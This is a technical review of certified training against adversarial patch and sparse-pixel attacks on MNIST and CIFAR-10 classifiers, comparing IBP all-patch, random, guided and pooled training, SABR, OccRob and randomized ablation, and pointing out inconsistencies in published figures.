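The first inequality is the usual guarantee of an IBP loss. Wong and Kolter prove a version of it for every loss that rises as any margin falls and stays the same when all scores shift equally, which allows margins to replace scores in the formula. The second inequality holds because m(y) is never larger than m(l, y). It becomes an equality when one placement has the lowest bound against every class.

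The all-patch loss exceeds the loss at the worst placement by less than log K, where K is the number of wrong classes and is at least 2. With ten classes, this limit is about 2.2. The limit follows from two bounds, where a is the largest value of exp(−m(y)). The placement that produces a has a loss of at least log(1 + a), and the all-patch loss is at most log(1 + Ka). When all the bounds m(y) are large and positive, both losses are close to zero.

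Ordinary IBP already has this kind of slack inside a single box, because the patch content that most favours "cat" may differ from the content that most favours "dog". Taking minima over placements extends the slack from the patch's content to its position.

The minima also determine which placements influence the weights. Unless there are ties, each m(y) comes from one placement, so with ten classes the gradient for an image passes through at most nine placements. All-patch training must still propagate every box to find those placements.

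### Training on every placement

Chiang and colleagues used all-patch training on three small networks, with 2×2 and 5×5 patches on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The patch could be anywhere in the image, even over the object to be recognised.

- The fully connected network has one hidden layer of 255 units.
- The two-layer convolutional network has 4 and 8 channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units.
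- The four-layer convolutional network has 4, 4, 8 and 8 channels, followed by two fully connected layers of 256 units.

These networks are small even for certified training. The smallest of the three networks in Gowal and colleagues' main experiments has convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels.

Training used the Adam optimiser without weight decay. The learning rate stayed constant while the intervals widened, then halved every ten passes. With one box per placement of a 2×2 patch, the 100 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images require about 4.4 billion boxes, and the 200 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 require about 9.6 billion.

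Training on CIFAR-10 took an average of 56.4 GPU-hours for 2×2 patches and 45.8 for 5×5 patches, on Nvidia 2080 Ti cards. The 19% drop in time is close to the 18% drop in the number of placements. For MNIST, the paper's comparison of training strategies lists 9.3 and 8.4 hours. According to the caption, all-patch times are the time on four GPUs multiplied by four, but the per-network times in the appendix average 37.0 and 33.6 hours. The shorter MNIST times therefore appear to be elapsed times on four GPUs that were not multiplied. Based on the appendix figures, training all twelve networks took about 520 GPU-hours.

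### Certified accuracy by dataset and network

The table gives certified accuracy followed by clean accuracy, in per cent. The figures for individual networks come from the appendix, and the averages match those in the paper's comparison of training strategies.

| Dataset and patch | Fully connected | Two convolutional layers | Four convolutional layers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 91.5 / 98.5 | 91.4 / 98.6 | 91.6 / 98.5 | 91.5 / 98.5 |
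| MNIST, 5×5 | 62.0 / 94.0 | 59.6 / 91.9 | 59.7 / 90.0 | 60.4 / 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 35.5 / 50.8 | 42.6 / 52.4 | 41.6 / 49.6 | 39.9 / 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 18.8 / 31.1 | 22.3 / 35.5 | 25.0 / 34.0 | 22.0 / 33.5 |

No architecture was best throughout. The fully connected network did best on MNIST with 5×5 patches and worst on CIFAR-10 with both sizes.

A classifier that gives the same answer to every image is immune to all patches. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, its clean and certified accuracy are both 10%. The networks' average certified accuracy of 22.0% for 5×5 patches is a little more than twice that. For patches of this size, the networks certify about two thirds of the images they classify correctly on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Certified accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST mainly because the networks misclassify so many unmodified CIFAR-10 images.

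The paper's comparison with earlier defences gives different certified accuracies for IBP: 91.6%, 62.0%, 41.6% and 24.9%, in the order of the table. According to the caption, all results are averages over three models, but these four match single networks in the appendix, apart from rounding. The 62.0% comes from the fully connected network and the other three from the four-layer network. They are not always the best results either, since the two-layer network reached 42.6% on CIFAR-10 with 2×2 patches.

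Two of the clean accuracies in that comparison are also about one point below the appendix figures for the same networks, at 92.9% instead of 94.0% and 48.6% instead of 49.6%. The fully connected MNIST networks that Chiang and colleagues released with their code have certified accuracies of 91.51% and 61.85%, close to the appendix figures. The released 5×5 network has a clean accuracy of 93.81%, so the 92.9% is probably a mistake.

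### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Chiang and colleagues also attacked their certified networks with the iterative gradient attack they had used on the earlier defences. All figures in the next table are percentages. The last column repeats the averages above, and the other columns come from their comparison of defences.

| Dataset and patch | Undefended, under attack | IBP, under attack | IBP, certified | IBP, certified (average) |
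|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 80.1 | 93.9 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 5×5 | 3.3 | 66.1 | 62.0 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 25.4 | 45.2 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 0.4 | 29.1 | 24.9 | 22.0 |

Without a defence, 5×5 patches defeated the networks almost completely. The certified accuracies are also higher than what the two broken heuristic defences achieve under attacks that account for them. On CIFAR-10 with 2×2 patches, for example, the certified accuracy is 41.6%, while the heuristic defences reach 24.2% and 20.2% under attack.

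For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, the attack left 29.1% of images correctly classified and the proof covered 24.9%. Weak attacks and loose bounds can both contribute to this 4.2-point gap. An attacker can use the gradient to improve a patch's content, but it helps little in choosing among 784 placements. Chiang and colleagues cite a stronger attack from other work that found 47% more adversarial examples than a gradient-based one.

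An exact solver can separate the two causes, and Gowal and colleagues used one for small changes to every pixel. On the MNIST network whose error rate they had bounded between 2.11% and 2.23%, IBP alone failed to certify 2.92% of images. Loose bounds therefore accounted for at least 0.69 of the 0.81 percentage points between the attack and IBP results. This may not hold for patches, where the input intervals are far wider, and Chiang and colleagues report no exact check of their networks.

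The size of the gap is uncertain. The attack results come from 400 random images, which gives a standard error of up to 2.3 points at 29.1%. These results also seem to come from different networks than the certified figures beside them. One network's accuracy on 400 images must be a multiple of 0.25%, but no such multiple rounds to 93.9%, 66.1% or 29.1%. All three could be averages over three networks. If they are, they should be compared with the last column, and the gap for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 is 7.1 points.

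None of this affects the certified accuracies, which do not depend on an attack. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) likewise ranks IBP and later patch defences by certified accuracy and leaves the attack results to an appendix.

### The loss of clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the undefended networks classified about 66% of unmodified images correctly. All-patch training reduced this to an average of 50.9% for 2×2 patches and 33.5% for 5×5 patches. On MNIST, it did not reduce clean accuracy for 2×2 patches, but clean accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.0% for 5×5 patches.

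Whether all-patch training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy on unmodified images by 33.0 points and raises accuracy on attacked ones by at least 21.6 points, from at most 0.4% to at least 22.0%. If all errors are equally harmful, these figures guarantee a net benefit only when attackers patch more than about 60% of the images. For 5×5 patches on MNIST, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 10%. An error that an attacker chooses may do far more harm than a random one, which would lower both thresholds.

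Some of the loss comes from IBP training, which restricts the weights to keep the interval bounds tight. In experiments with small changes to every pixel, Mao and colleagues found that propagating larger boxes during training restricts the weights more. The patch results fit this pattern, since a 5×5 patch on a colour image can change 75 input values and a 2×2 patch only 12.

The restriction can also be stronger than robustness requires. When Mao and colleagues shrank the boxes that SABR propagates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, both clean and certified accuracy rose until the boxes were 40% of the full width. All-patch training always ends with full-sized boxes, so it may lower clean accuracy without raising certified accuracy.

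The published figures also show only one trade-off between clean and certified accuracy in each setting. Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training methods should be compared across a range of trade-offs, and they often improved on published results by tuning existing methods more thoroughly. One value they tuned is the weight of the ordinary loss on unmodified images. Chiang and colleagues dropped this loss and do not report whether keeping it would have raised clean accuracy.

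Network size also affects accuracy. Even without a defence, 66% is low for CIFAR-10, and Chiang and colleagues describe a wider network with 17 million parameters that reaches about 89%, presumably with ordinary training. Training it on every placement would have taken too much compute, so they used methods that propagate only a few placements per image.

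## Training on fewer placements

All-patch training propagates hundreds of boxes per image to find the few that affect the weights. Chiang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce this computation. Random-patch training propagates a few placements drawn at random. Guided-patch training uses a helper network to choose the placements. Bound pooling starts with every placement but merges neighbouring ones partway through the network.

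These methods change only the training loss. The final check still covers every placement, so skipping placements during training can't make a certificate wrong, though it can reduce the number of certified images. For 2×2 patches on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the check requires about 9.6 million boxes, while 200 training passes with 20 placements per image require 200 million.

### Random placements

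At each training step, random-patch training draws a small subset S of the placements and uses the lowest margin bound within S for each wrong class. A minimum over fewer placements can't be lower, so this loss never exceeds the all-patch loss. The random-patch loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the worst placement may lie outside S.

With a random sample of placements, the network trains on moderately bad placements and seldom on the worst. If all N placements are ranked by their bound against one class, lowest first, k random draws split the ranking into k + 1 gaps of equal average length. The lowest bound in the sample therefore has an average rank of (N + 1)/(k + 1). For the 961 placements of a 2×2 patch on CIFAR-10, that average rank is 481 for one draw, 87 for 10 draws and 46 for 20.

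The sampled placements change from step to step. If each pass draws ten new placements for every image, a given placement has an 88% chance of being drawn for that image at least once in 200 passes, but only a 56% chance during the 79 passes at full interval width.

Training on one placement can also help at other placements, because neighbouring patches overlap and a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere. With a single random 2×2 placement per step on CIFAR-10, the two small convolutional networks reached 29.1% and 32.4% certified accuracy, while the fully connected network reached only 3.2%. Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, since the fully connected network did best of the three on MNIST, with 84.3%.

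### Placements chosen by a helper network

Guided-patch training uses a U-net to look for the bad placements without propagating bounds for all of them. A U-net is a type of convolutional network that turns an image into a map of values. Here the map contains a predicted margin bound for every placement and class, or 31 × 31 × 10 = 9,610 predictions for 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10.

For each class, a softmax turns the predictions into probabilities over the placements, and the method uses these to draw one placement at random. The lowest predicted bounds should get the highest probabilities, so the softmax presumably acts on the negated predictions. With ten classes, this gives ten placements per image. IBP computes their actual bounds, and the classifier trains on the lowest ones, as in random-patch training. The U-net then trains on the squared difference between its predictions and the actual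 bounds at the drawn placements, the only ones for which IBP has computed bounds. Because the method draws at random instead of always taking the lowest prediction, it sometimes tries placements that the U-net wrongly predicts to be safe.

With so many placements, the softmax strongly favors one only if its predicted bound is much lower than the rest. Suppose the U-net correctly predicts that one placement has a bound 3 lower than the other 960, which are all equal. The probability of sampling that placement is e³/(e³ + 960), or about 2%, compared with 0.1% under uniform sampling. To reach 50%, its bound would have to be about 6.9 lower than the rest. Bad placements probably come in clusters, which makes it easier to sample one of them.

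### Cost and accuracy on the small networks

The table gives certified accuracy, clean accuracy and GPU-hours, averaged over the three small networks. The number after each method is how many placements it uses per image. For all-patch training on MNIST, the GPU-hours are averages from the appendix.

| Training | MNIST, 2×2 | MNIST, 5×5 | CIFAR-10, 2×2 | CIFAR-10, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-patch | 91.5 / 98.5 / 37.0 h | 60.4 / 92.0 / 33.6 h | 39.9 / 50.9 / 56.4 h | 22.0 / 33.5 / 45.8 h |
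| Random, 1 | 82.9 / 98.5 / 0.2 h | 24.1 / 96.9 / 0.4 h | 21.6 / 53.6 / 0.6 h | 6.1 / 43.6 / 0.6 h |
| Random, 5 | 86.6 / 98.6 / 0.3 h | 42.1 / 95.8 / 0.3 h | 32.3 / 52.9 / 0.7 h | 14.6 / 39.0 / 0.7 h |
| Random, 10 | 87.7 / 98.6 / 0.3 h | 49.6 / 95.6 / 0.3 h | 35.6 / 51.9 / 0.8 h | 18.6 / 38.8 / 0.8 h |
| Guided, 10 | 88.9 / 98.6 / 2.2 h | 53.1 / 95.0 / 2.6 h | 36.0 / 52.4 / 3.7 h | 18.8 / 37.9 / 3.7 h |

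On CIFAR-10 with 2×2 patches, training on ten random placements took about a seventieth as long as training on all placements and lowered certified accuracy by 4.3 points. Guided training took about a fifteenth as long and lowered it by 3.9 points. The losses were largest on MNIST with 5×5 patches, at 10.8 points for random training and 7.3 for guided training.

Chiang and colleagues state that all-patch training takes 30 to 70 times as long as random-patch training and 4 to 15 times as long as guided-patch training. The low ends of these ranges come from the MNIST times that were apparently not multiplied by four. All-patch training on MNIST used over 100 times as many GPU-hours as training on ten random placements, and 13 to 17 times as many as guided-patch training.

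Clean accuracy mostly rises when training uses fewer placements. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, it is 33.5% with all placements, 38.8% with ten random ones and 43.6% with one. A smaller sample gives a lower loss, so training restricts the weights less. The number of placements therefore affects the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, as well as the amount of computation.

### Merging neighbouring placements

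Bound pooling sends every placement through the first layer separately. It then groups adjacent placements, for example in 4×4 blocks, and merges each group's intervals into one set. For each unit, the merged interval runs from the lowest lower bound in the group to the highest upper bound. Only the merged intervals go through the remaining layers.

The resulting bounds are valid for every placement in the block. Each merged interval contains the intervals it replaces, so it contains every value the unit can take under any of the 16 placements. The usual induction over layers then applies.

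The bounds become looser because the merged box also contains combinations that no single placement produces. The single enclosing box has the same problem, but here it is limited to one block and occurs at an inner layer. In the earlier four-pixel example, x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄. Suppose the first layer only copies the pixels. The lower bound on the margin is 0.5 for a one-pixel patch on x₁ and 0.6 for one on x₂. After merging, both pixels range over [0, 1] at once, and the bound falls to 0 + 0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3, the same as for a patch that covers both pixels.

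Pooling can only lower the margin bounds, and sampling can only raise them. For the same weights, therefore,

loss on sampled placements ≤ all-patch loss ≤ loss on pooled bounds.

The results on the four-layer network fit this ordering. Each cell gives certified accuracy followed by clean accuracy.

| Training | MNIST, 2×2 | MNIST, 5×5 | CIFAR-10, 2×2 | CIFAR-10, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-patch | 91.6 / 98.5 | 59.7 / 90.0 | 41.6 / 49.6 | 25.0 / 34.0 |
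| Pooled in 2×2 blocks | 91.1 / 98.0 | 54.2 / 85.2 | 39.4 / 48.1 | 24.2 / 32.4 |
| Pooled in 4×4 blocks | 89.9 / 97.2 | 38.3 / 70.4 | 37.1 / 44.9 | 20.6 / 28.3 |
| Guided, 10 | 88.9 / 98.7 | 53.2 / 94.0 | 39.8 / 53.0 | 23.0 / 36.1 |

Sampling lowers certified accuracy but usually raises clean accuracy, whereas pooling lowers both. The final check treats every placement separately, so pooling's lower certified accuracy comes from the trained weights, not from loose bounds at test time. On MNIST with 2×2 patches, the paper's text gives a loss of 0.7% from 4×4 blocks, but the reported accuracies differ by 1.7 points.

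Pooling also saves little time. On CIFAR-10 with 2×2 patches, merging 16 placements into one cut training from 22.5 to 16.3 hours, probably on four GPUs both times. Guided training took 4.0 hours on one GPU. Most of the computation evidently happens before the merge, where the first layer still processes every placement. Chiang and colleagues also tried merging in two stages, in 2×2 blocks after the first layer and again after the second. For fixed weights, this can't give looser bounds than a single 4×4 merge, but after training, certified accuracy was only slightly higher for 2×2 patches (37.4%) and was lower for 5×5 patches (19.1%).

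### A larger network

On a fixed small network, all-patch training gives the best certified accuracy. But sampling gave the best overall result because it made training possible for the network with 17 million parameters, which has five wide convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 units. Chiang and colleagues estimated that all-patch training of this network would take 360 hours. The other all-patch times in the comparison are elapsed times on four GPUs, so the estimate probably corresponds to about 1,440 GPU-hours.

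The results on CIFAR-10 are again certified accuracy, clean accuracy and training time.

| Training | 2×2 patch | 5×5 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 | 49.0 / 64.7 / 9.5 h | 29.9 / 48.6 / 9.4 h |
| Random, 20 | 50.8 / 64.4 / 15.8 h | 30.3 / 47.8 / 15.4 h |
| Guided, 10 | 49.2 / 66.5 / 12.2 h | 29.0 / 48.4 / 12.4 h |
| Guided, 20 | 51.9 / 65.8 / 22.4 h | 29.6 / 47.6 / 23.8 h |

The best certified accuracies are 51.9% for 2×2 patches and 30.3% for 5×5 patches, compared with 42.6% and 25.0% for the best small networks trained on every placement. Chiang and colleagues describe the improvement for 2×2 patches as over 10%. This is correct relative to the four-layer network, but the two-layer network was one point better than that. Even the slowest of these runs took less GPU time than all-patch training of the smallest convolutional network.

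The large network's improvement came from classifying more images correctly. For 2×2 patches, it certified 79% of the images it classified correctly, and the small all-patch networks certified 78% on average. For 5×5 patches, the shares were 63% and 66%. Certified training still lowered the large network's clean accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Mao and colleagues later studied how network size affects IBP training against small changes to every pixel. On CIFAR-10, they varied the width of a standard seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual size. Certified accuracy on the training images rose with width throughout this range, with diminishing returns. Adding layers helped only up to seven. The large patch network is wide and only moderately deep, which fits this pattern. On test images, however, doubling the width of the seven-layer network raised certified accuracy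 by only 0.3 points at ε = 2/255 and lowered it by 0.2 points at 8/255. The patch experiments may have gained more from larger networks because they started from networks with only 4 to 8 channels per convolutional layer.

Later papers use these figures as the IBP baseline. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2023) lists the results for both patch sizes, and *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* quotes the 5×5 result. The baseline is a network trained on 20 placements per image. Nobody knows how well all-patch training would have done on that network, but on the four-layer network it beat guided training by about two points for both patch sizes.

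### How much the U-net adds

Chiang and colleagues write that guided training consistently beats random training by a slim margin, which they take as a sign that the U-net learns to predict the lowest bounds. The results for individual networks show a consistent advantage only on MNIST, where, with ten placements per image, guided training did better on all three networks, by 1.2 to 1.3 points for 2×2 patches and by 2.7 to 4.2 points for 5×5 patches. On CIFAR-10, random training did better on the two-layer network for both patch sizes, and the fully connected network gained at most half a point from guidance. On the large network, guidance helped with 2×2 patches, but random training did better with 5×5 patches at both 10 and 20 placements.

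Many of these differences are no larger than the variation expected between training runs. The large guided network for 2×2 patches that Chiang and colleagues released with their code has a certified accuracy of 53.0%, but the paper reports 51.9% for the same method. This 1.1-point difference equals the advantage of guided over random training with 20 placements. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, five random 2×2 placements gave a better result than ten (39.5% against 38.6%).

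Comparing methods at an equal number of placements also favours guidance, because it leaves out the time the U-net takes. For 5×5 patches on the large network, ten random placements gave 29.9% certified accuracy in 9.4 hours, while 20 guided ones gave 29.6% in 23.8 hours. On the small CIFAR-10 networks, guided training took more than four times as long as random training with ten placements. Going from five to ten random placements added only 0.1 hours and raised certified accuracy by 3.3 points for 2×2 patches. Using the U-net's time for more random placements might therefore have worked at least as well, but Chiang and colleagues don't report testing this. Their results show a benefit from the U-net on MNIST, but no reliable benefit on CIFAR-10.

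### Smaller boxes instead of fewer boxes

Random-patch training skips most of the boxes and propagates the rest at full width, whereas SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) shrinks the box. Müller, Eckert and colleagues developed SABR in *Certified Training* (2022) for small changes to every pixel. At each training step, an attack searches the full box of radius ε for a harmful image. SABR then places a box of radius λε around that image, where λ is between 0 and 1, moves it inwards if it extends beyond the full box, and propagates only this small box. For a pixel with value 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the full interval is [0.4, 0.6]. If the attack sets the pixel to 0.6, SABR propagates [0.56, 0.6].

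As with sampled placements, the training loss is no longer a bound on the worst case, and the certificate comes from a separate check of the full set. Müller and colleagues name the patch defence as an earlier method that propagates subsets of the attacker's options. They note that the number of boxes needed to cover all patches grows only linearly with the number of pixels, so one can check them all at the end, whereas the number of smaller boxes needed to cover a full ε-box grows exponentially. For example, covering the ε-box of a CIFAR-10 image with boxes a tenth as wide would take 10³⁰⁷² of them.

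In Müller and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy was ten points higher than IBP's. One reason is that halving the box more than halves the average interval width after a ReLU layer. Müller and colleagues prove that this width grows faster than in proportion to the input width when the layer's inputs tend to be negative, as they do in trained networks.

A patch version could sample a placement, use an attack to find harmful content for it, and let each patch pixel vary only within a short interval around that content. No published experiment appears to have tried this. Small boxes have helped with at least one other problem, training variational autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct data). *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) reports a preliminary CIFAR-10 test in which boxes a tenth of the full width reduced the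 error without an attack from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151. But that test also concerned small changes to every pixel.

The benefit may not carry over to patches, since SABR certifies hardly more images than IBP when the intervals are wider. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 35.2% for SABR at ε = 8/255, averaged over four runs, while Müller and colleagues list 35.0% for IBP. Kaulen and colleagues compared training methods and found IBP among the best choices at this radius for high clean accuracy. They warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of attack.

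It is unclear whether a patch resembles the small or the large radius. One rough measure is the sum of the input radii, which determines the width of a first-layer unit's interval if the unit takes the whole image as input with weights of equal size. On CIFAR-10 this sum is 6 for a 2×2 patch, 24 for ε = 2/255, 37.5 for a 5×5 patch and 96 for ε = 8/255. By this measure, SABR would have a better chance with small patches. However, a convolutional unit whose window lies under the patch has a far wider interval than it would at either radius.

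Verification would also be difficult. Intervals are usually precise enough to verify IBP-trained networks, but not networks trained on small boxes. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, certified accuracy fell quickly with intervals but rose at first with the most precise verifier they tried. Intervals may also be too imprecise for networks trained on random patches. The certified accuracy of those networks fell as the sample shrank, but Chiang and colleagues checked them only with intervals. A more precise verifier might certify more of their images, but it would have to run once per placement. De Palma allows up to 600 seconds per image. If each run took the full 600 seconds, checking all 784 placements of a 5×5 patch on one CIFAR-10 image would take more than five days.

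## Other patch shapes, fractional positions and scattered pixels

A certificate for square patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square, but not a long, thin sticker with the same area. Chiang and colleagues tested whether training on squares helps against such shapes by certifying the trained networks against rectangles, lines, diamonds and parallelograms with about as many pixels as the squares. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

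| Dataset | Pixels | Square | Parallelogram | Diamond | Line | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | – |
| MNIST | 16 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 46.7 | 55.4 |
| MNIST | 25 | 59.7 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 32.4 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.8 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 46.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 25.1 |

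The benefit of training on squares carries over to the other shapes, but each shape needs its own proof, with an IBP pass for every placement. Another network trained on squares could give quite different results. A guarantee for squares would cover a 25-pixel line only if the squares were at least 25×25, which is most of the image. A symmetric 25-pixel diamond is seven pixels across, so it would need a 7×7 square, which has almost twice as many pixels for the attacker to change.

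The paper reports losses of no more than 5% in most cases on MNIST and no more than 6% on CIFAR-10, but its own figures are less favourable. The 16-pixel rectangle loses 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, and five of the eleven results for other shapes on MNIST are more than 5 points below the square's, with a largest gap of 27.3 points. The rectangle column is a harsher test because it gives the worst result over several rectangles, some with slightly more pixels than the square. The larger rectangles were unavoidable for 25 pixels, since the only rectangles with exactly 25 pixels are the square itself and the line.

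Chiang and colleagues attribute the drop for lines to their smaller overlap with the squares used in training. A line also widens the intervals of more units in a convolutional layer than a square does, but widens each one less on average. Away from the image border, a 5×5 square overlaps 49 positions of a 3×3 window, while a 25-pixel line overlaps 81. Those windows contain an average of 4.6 pixels the attacker can change for the square and 2.8 for the line.

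Robustness transferred better in the CIFAR-10 experiments than in the MNIST ones, but this may be due to the networks, which also differed. The results for 4-pixel and 25-pixel squares match those of the small four-layer network trained on every placement for MNIST, and those of the network with 17 million parameters trained on 20 random placements for CIFAR-10. If an attacker can choose among these shapes, certified accuracy can be no higher than it is against the most damaging single shape, which for 25-pixel patches is 32.4% on MNIST and 25.1% on CIFAR-10.

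### Patches that fall between pixels

The edges of a real sticker rarely line up with the pixel grid, so pixels along its border mix the sticker's colour with the background. A certificate for a slightly larger square covers this case. For example, a 4×4 patch touches at most five rows and five columns, and each mixed pixel still has a value between 0 and 1, so a 5×5 certificate covers the patch at any fractional position.

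Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, make the position itself an input. They build a small network that takes the position of a rectangle and outputs the covered image, then attach it to the front of the classifier. If the rectangle starts at column a and is w columns wide, the share of column i that it covers is

cᵢ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i + 1 − a − w)).

The two inner terms measure how far the column lies outside the left and right edges. A rectangle one pixel wide at a = 1.5 covers half of column 1 and half of column 2. The network computes the share rⱼ of each row in the same way and combines it with the column share cᵢ to get each pixel's coverage, s = ReLU(cᵢ + rⱼ − 1). A patch of colour μ changes a pixel of value x to x + s(μ − x). For example, a black one-pixel patch halfway between two pixels in the same column changes their values from 0.6 and 0.72 to 0.3 and 0.36.

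This formula understates the coverage when the patch is misaligned with the pixel grid both horizontally and vertically. The covered area of a pixel is cᵢrⱼ, which exceeds cᵢ + rⱼ − 1 by (1 − cᵢ)(1 − rⱼ). A one-pixel patch centred on the point where four pixels meet covers a quarter of each, but the formula gives s = 0 for all four. With larger patches, the error affects only the pixels at the patch's corners.

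OccRob passes the combined network to Marabou, an exact solver for networks with ReLUs, which either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Plain intervals would fail here because if a and its row counterpart range over the whole image, every pixel's coverage ranges from 0 to 1. For a patch with free contents, this gives the same single box around all patched images as before. To save time, OccRob splits the range of positions into smaller pieces and checks the most likely wrong classes first.

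The patch may have one fixed colour, or each covered pixel may change independently by up to ε. An ε of 1 would allow any content, but the largest value in the experiments was 0.40. The second kind of patch causes another problem at fractional positions, where a pixel's change Δ should be multiplied by its coverage s. Marabou cannot multiply two variables, so the implementation uses ReLU(s + Δ − 1) for positive changes and the mirrored expression for negative ones. This is exact for full coverage, but a half-covered pixel with Δ = 0.1 does not change at all, when it should change by 0.05. The proofs therefore do not apply to some of the images that the definition allows.

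Guo and colleagues verified single-colour squares from 1×1 to 10×10, and 2×2 and 5×5 squares that change pixel values by up to ε. Their networks were fully connected, had 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, and classified MNIST digits or German traffic signs. On an MNIST network with 600 ReLUs, they found 25 of 30 images robust to 5×5 patches at ε = 0.05, but only 8 at ε = 0.40. On a traffic-sign network with 343 ReLUs, the number fell from 12 to 2 of the 21 images with reported results. At ε = 0.40, verifying a robust MNIST image took almost six minutes on average. The method handles a larger set of positions than IBP, but it restricts the patch contents more and was tested only on very small networks.

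### Bounding the effect of scattered pixels

In a sparse attack, the attacker may change any k pixels in the image, so the changed pixels have no fixed shape. An MNIST image has 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, far too many to propagate a separate box for each. Chiang and colleagues avoid listing the sets by changing only how IBP bounds the first layer.

A first-layer unit computes zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ. Changing pixel j from xⱼ to x′ⱼ shifts the unit by Wᵢⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ). Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the shift is at most |Wᵢⱼ| in either direction. Since at most k pixels change, the total shift is at most

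Tᵢ = the sum of the k largest values of |Wᵢⱼ| over all pixels j.

The unit therefore stays between zᵢ − Tᵢ and zᵢ + Tᵢ whichever pixels the attacker picks. Later layers use the ordinary IBP rules, so the earlier proof by induction applies to them. One pass through the network covers all the possible sets of pixels.

The bound allows any pixel to move by a full unit in either direction, whatever its actual value. In the earlier four-pixel example, x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), and a unit computing x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ has the value 1.4. For k = 1 the bound gives the interval [0.4, 2.4]. But x₁ can fall by 0.9 and rise by only 0.1, and the exact interval is [0.5, 1.6]. For any single-channel image, the bound's interval is at most twice as wide as the exact one. For each of the k pixels with the largest weights, the distances it can fall and rise add up to 1, so the exact interval has a width of at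 least Tᵢ, while the bound's interval has a width of 2Tᵢ.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen remove this looseness by computing the exact range of any linear function of the image. For each pixel, they compute the largest decrease in the function that it can cause within its own range, summed over the colour channels, and then add up the k largest decreases. They do the same for increases.

Even exact first-layer intervals lose information, because each unit's bound can come from a different set of changed pixels. Suppose two units copy two pixels, both of value 0.8, and the margin is their sum minus 0.6. If only one pixel can change, the margin is at least 0.2. IBP allows both units to be 0 at once, so its lower bound is −0.6.

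This problem is worse in convolutional networks. A 3×3 window on a greyscale image has only nine weights, so for k = 4 the bound includes nearly half of them. When k is 9 or more, it includes all nine in every window at once, as if the entire image could vary. In a fully connected network on MNIST, each unit has 784 weights. If they are equally large, ten pixels account for only 1.3% of the total.

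The results are consistent with this. On MNIST with four changed pixels, Chiang and colleagues certified 90.8% of images with a fully connected network and 75.9% with a convolutional network that had 3×3 windows. On CIFAR-10, they enlarged the windows in the convolutional network's first layer to tighten the bounds. With ten changed pixels, certified accuracy was 13.8% for 11×11 windows and 15.3% for 13×13, both well below the fully connected network's 25.6%.

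A 2×2 patch changes only four pixels, so the MNIST certificate for k = 4 also covers every 2×2 patch. Its certified accuracy of 90.8% is close to the 91.5% that the same fully connected architecture reached with all-patch training, and checking an image takes one pass instead of 729. The certificate for k = 10 covers every 3×3 patch and every ten-pixel line, with a certified accuracy of 86.8%. Covering 5×5 patches this way would require k = 25, but the paper gives no result for that value.

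### Comparison with randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get their guarantee from a vote. They keep a small random set of pixels, replace the others with a special "missing" value, and classify what remains. After repeating this many times, they predict the most common class. A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is among those kept. If the method keeps r of d pixels and the attacker changes k, the chance of keeping at least one changed pixel is

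Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r),

where C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from d. The attacker can change a class's share of the votes by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if the winning class has a share above ½ + Δ. The method estimates this share from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, whereas an IBP certificate involves no chance.

Chiang and colleagues compared the two approaches, using a separate fully connected network for each k and a single ablation model based on the much larger ResNet-18. The figures are certified accuracy followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

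| Dataset | k | IBP | Randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 96.0 / 98.4 | 90.3 / 96.7 |
| MNIST | 4 | 90.8 / 97.8 | 79.1 / 96.7 |
| MNIST | 10 | 86.8 / 95.2 | 29.2 / 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 40.0 / 48.4 | 68.6 / 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31.2 / 42.2 | 61.3 / 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25.6 / 37.0 | 45.0 / 78.3 |

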